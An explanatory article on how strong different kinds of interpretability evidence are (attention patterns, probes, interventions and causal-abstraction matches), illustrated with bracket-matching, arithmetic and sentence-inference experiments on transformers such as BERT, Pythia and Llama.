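An explanation is most trustworthy when it correctly predicts how a network's answers change after an intervention, including on inputs nested more deeply than those researchers used to find the explanation. Attention patterns and probe results are weaker evidence. Even a perfect match between a network and an algorithm can be misleading, because a flexible enough comparison method can match a network to an algorithm it doesn't use.

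From weakest to strongest, the main kinds of evidence are:

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | Where a head gets information | What the rest of the network does with it |
| Probe | That hidden states contain some information | Whether the network uses it |
| Intervention on one part | That the part can affect the answer | Other parts that do the same job, and untested inputs |
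| Match with a whole algorithm | That swapping intermediate values changes the answers as the algorithm requires | Rival algorithms that fit equally well, and links created by the comparison itself |

### Flat attention can solve the bracket task

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers have argued since 2019 about whether attention is enough to explain a model. Brackets are a good test case because the pattern to look for is obvious. We would expect a model that works like a stack to attend to the latest bracket still open, and Ebrahimi and colleagues saw a head do this.

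*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* found that this pattern is not typical. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 symbols, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the networks chose the right closing bracket at least 97% of the time on strings like these, but most of their attention patterns didn't single out the latest open bracket.

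The attention patterns also varied between networks that differed only in their starting weights, so one network's pattern is a poor guide to another's. On a measure where random patterns differ by 2.85 on average, the networks' patterns differed by 2.20 with position codes and 2.27 without them.

The best solutions share a *balance condition*: the contributions of the two brackets in a closed pair should cancel out, because a closed pair has no bearing on which bracket must close next. If each closed pair left a small remainder instead, a string could begin with [ and continue with a thousand copies of (), and the remainders would outweigh the square bracket, the only one that still matters. The paper proves that two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth must satisfy this condition to predict perfectly at every length. With suitable later calculations,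 the condition is also sufficient.

A head can meet the condition while attending equally to every symbol. One way is for each opening bracket to add a code for its type and level, and for each closing bracket to subtract its partner's code. After ( [ ] the sum is:

(round, level 1) + (square, level 2) − (square, level 2) = (round, level 1)

This leaves a list of the open brackets, which later calculations can use to find the one that must close next. A plot of this head's attention would be completely flat, even though the network would hold the same information as a stack. When the researchers fixed the attention of real networks in this flat pattern, the networks still learned the task with more than 99% accuracy.

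Balance was also associated with accuracy on strings of 400 to 500 symbols. The researchers then penalised networks during training for changing their predictions when a block of matched brackets preceded the string. The penalty made the networks more balanced and more accurate on long strings.

Inspecting weights one matrix at a time is no more reliable. The paper also proves that two transformers can share an identical weight matrix and still compute different functions, so nobody could tell them apart from that matrix alone.

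### A probe can read what the network ignores

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with any answer. A probe could still read tense from a network trained on this version with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a network of the same design trained on mixed tenses and 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the pretrained word representations the networks started with.

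A complex probe may also learn to calculate nesting depth itself from simpler information in the hidden states. *Pareto Probing* (2020) describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, who compared a probe's accuracy on the real task with its accuracy on a control version. If the probe is about as accurate on both, its score reflects its own ability to learn.

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information by removing it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a transformer from 2018 that predicts words from their context. They trained a simple probe, deleted the directions it relied on, then trained another on what was left, repeating this until a probe could do no better than always choosing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage.

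BERT's accuracy at predicting words was 94% before any deletion:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 76% | 7% | 12% |

BERT clearly needed information about parts of speech. Phrase boundaries, which are closer to nesting, were easy to read from its internals, but removing them did not hurt its predictions when it could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT had already used the boundaries in earlier layers. When the word was hidden, removing them lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A removal test that finds no effect therefore applies only to the place in the network and the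 task it tested.

The fall from 94% to 7% is much weaker evidence about grammatical relations than it appears, because removing them meant deleting 738 directions, nearly all that BERT has, and deleting that many at random did almost as much damage.

A second control checks whether the deletion removed too much. Elazar and colleagues gave the network the correct labels back and retrained only its final step. Accuracy fully recovered for parts of speech but reached only 74% for grammatical relations, so that deletion had probably removed other information too.

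### One part may have a substitute

Intervening on one part of a network can make that part look more or less important than it is when other parts can do the same job. In the bracket experiments by Rai and colleagues, strengthening either of two separate sets of heads was enough to correct Pythia's errors. Researchers who studied only one set might conclude that Pythia couldn't close brackets without it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns against inferring that a part is necessary because it is sufficient, and against assuming that an effect found on some prompts will hold on others.

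Switching off a part has the opposite weakness. The answer may stay the same because another part takes over, even though the switched-off part normally produces it. *Position* (2026), which examines unstated assumptions in such research, notes that these experiments rest on the assumption that the chosen parts account for every route to the answer.

### Simplified versions can fail at new depths

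Researchers often simplify a network before trying to explain it, for example by keeping only the directions along which its hidden states vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) tested whether the simplified version still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. They tested the networks on choosing closing brackets whose opening partners were at least ten positions back. The networks chose correctly every time on new strings whose arrangements of opening and closing brackets had appeared in training, and nearly every time on new arrangements. On strings nested more deeply than those in training, their accuracy fell to about 75%.

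The networks seemed to use the two-layer method described by Yao and colleagues. Friedman and colleagues simplified the attention in the second layer, which looks up the open bracket, in three ways and compared the results with the original networks:

| Simplification | Familiar arrangements | New arrangements | Greater depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the main directions | Close match | Less accurate than the original | Less accurate than the original |
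| Replace each representation with the nearest of a few typical ones | Close match | Less accurate than the original | Less accurate than the original |
| Attend only to the highest-scoring symbol | Close match | Close match | Slightly more accurate than the original |

With just four directions kept, the simplified version reproduced nearly all the original's answers on familiar arrangements. But even with eight, it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original succeeded. Anyone who tested only familiar arrangements would have concluded that the discarded directions didn't matter.

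The errors suggest what the simplification lost. When the original and simplified versions made mistakes at shallow depths, they tended to attend to brackets two levels too high or too low. One of the main directions separates odd depths from even ones, which would make depths 4 and 6 easy to confuse. Beyond depth ten, the two versions made different mistakes, so the simplified one could explain the original's errors only at familiar depths.

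The third simplification had the opposite effect, making the network look more reliable at greater nesting depth than it was. This happened because the original network sometimes gave the right bracket the highest attention score but spread too much attention over the others.

An explanation based on shallowly nested inputs needs to be tested on deeper ones, and the test should check whether the explanation predicts the network's wrong answers. A perfect bracket-matching algorithm would be a poor explanation of a network that is right 75% of the time, because it would not predict any of the errors.

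How well a simplified model matches the original also depends on the test inputs. Friedman and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on Java code with up to three levels of nesting. Simplified versions matched the originals less well on other programming languages, but matched them no worse on more deeply nested Java. One possible reason is that the surrounding code often reveals which bracket comes next, so the test may have required little tracking of depth.

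### Swapping an inner value between two inputs

*Causal abstraction* tests a whole algorithm at once. Researchers pair each of the algorithm's intermediate values with a place in the network, then check that changing either one has the same effect on the answer. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that it calculates (*x* + *y*) + *z* and stores the inner sum, *x* + *y*, at a particular place:

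1. For (1 + 2) + 3, the algorithm stores 3 and answers 6.
2. For (4 + 5) + 6, it stores 9 and answers 15.
3. If the 9 replaces the 3 in the first calculation, the answer should become 9 + 3 = 12.

The researchers copy the hidden state at that place from the second run into the first. An answer of 12 supports the hypothesis. If the answer stays at 6, the copied state made no difference. If it becomes 15, the copied state contains more than the inner sum.

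One successful swap doesn't prove that the network stores *x* + *y*. A network that stored *y* + *z* instead would hold 11 for the second input, and copying that into the first calculation would also give 1 + 11 = 12. Changing the second input to (4 + 5) + 7 distinguishes the two explanations, because a network that stores *x* + *y* should still output 12, while one that stores *y* + *z* should output 13.

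The match is complete only if every swap gives the answer the algorithm requires, for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value. In practice, researchers report the share of swaps that do.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to BERT, which they had trained to judge how two sentences relate. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The correct answers came from a program that combines the parts of each sentence in a tree. BERT got 88% right, and swaps showed that it partly followed the program's structure. An LSTM got 46% right and showed no such structure. This is good evidence that BERT used part of the tree, but all the sentences came from one template, so the experiment couldn't test deeper trees.

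A swap may fail only because the researchers chose the wrong part of the network's representation to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a tiny network that computes AND correctly, with two neurons that each hold a mixture of both inputs. Copying the first neuron's value from "1 AND 1" into "0 AND 1" leaves the answer at 0, although it would change to 1 if that neuron held only the first input. If the researchers first rotate the pair of values by 20 degrees, each rotated value represents a single input and the swaps work.

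They therefore had a computer search for the best rotation. On a nested task, (*w* = *x*) = (*y* = *z*), they found where the network stored the results of the two inner comparisons, and every swap gave the required answer. In a second task, the network had to decide whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". The match was again perfect, but further tests showed that the network had stored the two words separately, not the relation between them.

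### Matching any algorithm to any network

A rotation is a simple way to translate between a network and an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the translation except that it must be reversible, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it never ends.
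- Every layer keeps enough information to identify the input.
- For each possible answer, every layer has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The network has enough places, in the right order, for the algorithm's intermediate values.

The second and third assumptions explain how this can happen. Since the hidden state identifies the input, the translation can compute any intermediate value from it. It can then map to a hidden state that makes the network output the answer the algorithm requires. The reasoning then takes place in the translation, and the network only has to produce the result.

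In experiments, flexible translations even matched networks that couldn't do the task. On the nested equality task, more than 80% of swaps succeeded in a network with random, untrained weights. Another experiment gave language models sentences in which, say, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana as the recipient. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size, and partial for two small trained models that had never learned the task.

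A model with 410 million weights began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation matched it almost perfectly from the start. Simpler translations, limited to rotations and reflections, followed the model's progress more closely.

Practical searches find less than the theorem allows. On the equality task, an algorithm that copied the first item never matched the network more than about half the time, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their translation. On the language task, a translation trained on one set of names failed on new names.

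### False links between unrelated directions

Simple translations can also go wrong. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can happen when one direction in the hidden states separates inputs by some feature and another direction changes the output. A translation can join the two directions, so that swapping the feature changes the answer even though the network itself never connects them.

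To show that an explanation can appear to fit a network that doesn't follow it, researchers invented a false rule of English. Under this rule, men take singular verbs and women take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". Pythia-1B, a small language model, doesn't follow the rule, but the researchers found a translation that made it appear to, by rotating the hidden state and then adjusting just two of its dimensions. Swaps based on the subject's gender then strongly affected whether the model preferred a singular or plural verb.

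That rule is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible one. Adding 27 and 64 requires carrying a one, while adding 18 and 11 does not. If a model stores whether to carry, copying that value from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. In the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model, rotations alone couldn't produce this effect reliably, but the slightly more flexible translation could.

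Two checks suggested that the link was false:

- *Removal.* Deleting the two dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Deleting random pairs left it at about 99.1%. Other parts may have compensated, so this check isn't decisive.
- *Geometry.* The researchers moved hidden states around the plane formed by the two dimensions and recorded the answers. For a genuine feature, the agreement of verbs with singular and plural subjects, ordinary inputs already lay in the regions that produce their own answers. For the carry and the gender rule, they all lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the direction that separated them was at right angles to the one that changed the output.

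Researchers disagree about how much such cases matter. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) describes a related illusion in which an intervention works through a normally dormant pathway. Defenders of causal abstraction have replied that using such a pathway isn't necessarily a fault. *Parasite Features* makes a stronger objection, because its method joins directions that are unrelated in the network's normal operation.

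### How to make a match more convincing

The simplest response is to limit how complex the translation can be. Sutter and colleagues recommend this when researchers have reason to think that the network stores the relevant information in a simple form. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a translation's complexity against how well it matches. An untrained network is a useful baseline. If the same search finds an equally good match there, the match is not evidence of what the trained network learned.

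Testing the translation on new inputs can catch memorisation, as the test with new names did. A test for recursion should also use more deeply nested inputs. Researchers could fit a translation on formulas with up to three levels, freeze it, and swap inner values in formulas with four or five. None of the matching experiments above did this, since their tasks had either a fixed structure or no nesting.

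Success at new depths would be strong evidence that the network handles each level in the same way, but failure would be harder to interpret. The path finder studied by Brinkmann and colleagues performs the same step with a different head in each layer, so a translation fitted to one layer might not work in the next. The faster methods for evaluating formulas may also produce no inner value to swap.

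Researchers should also compare each algorithm with its alternatives, using swaps for which the algorithms predict different answers. Suppose a place in a network seems to store the value of (0 XOR 1), which is 1. It might instead store the two digits and leave the XOR for later, much as the network in the "dog" and "mammal" task stored two words. Swapping the whole state can't distinguish these explanations, because both predict the same answer. Researchers can instead look for a part of the state that holds only the first digit. If changing that part from 0 to 1 has the same effect as changing the input to (1 XOR 1), the network hasn't yet evaluated the bracket at that point.
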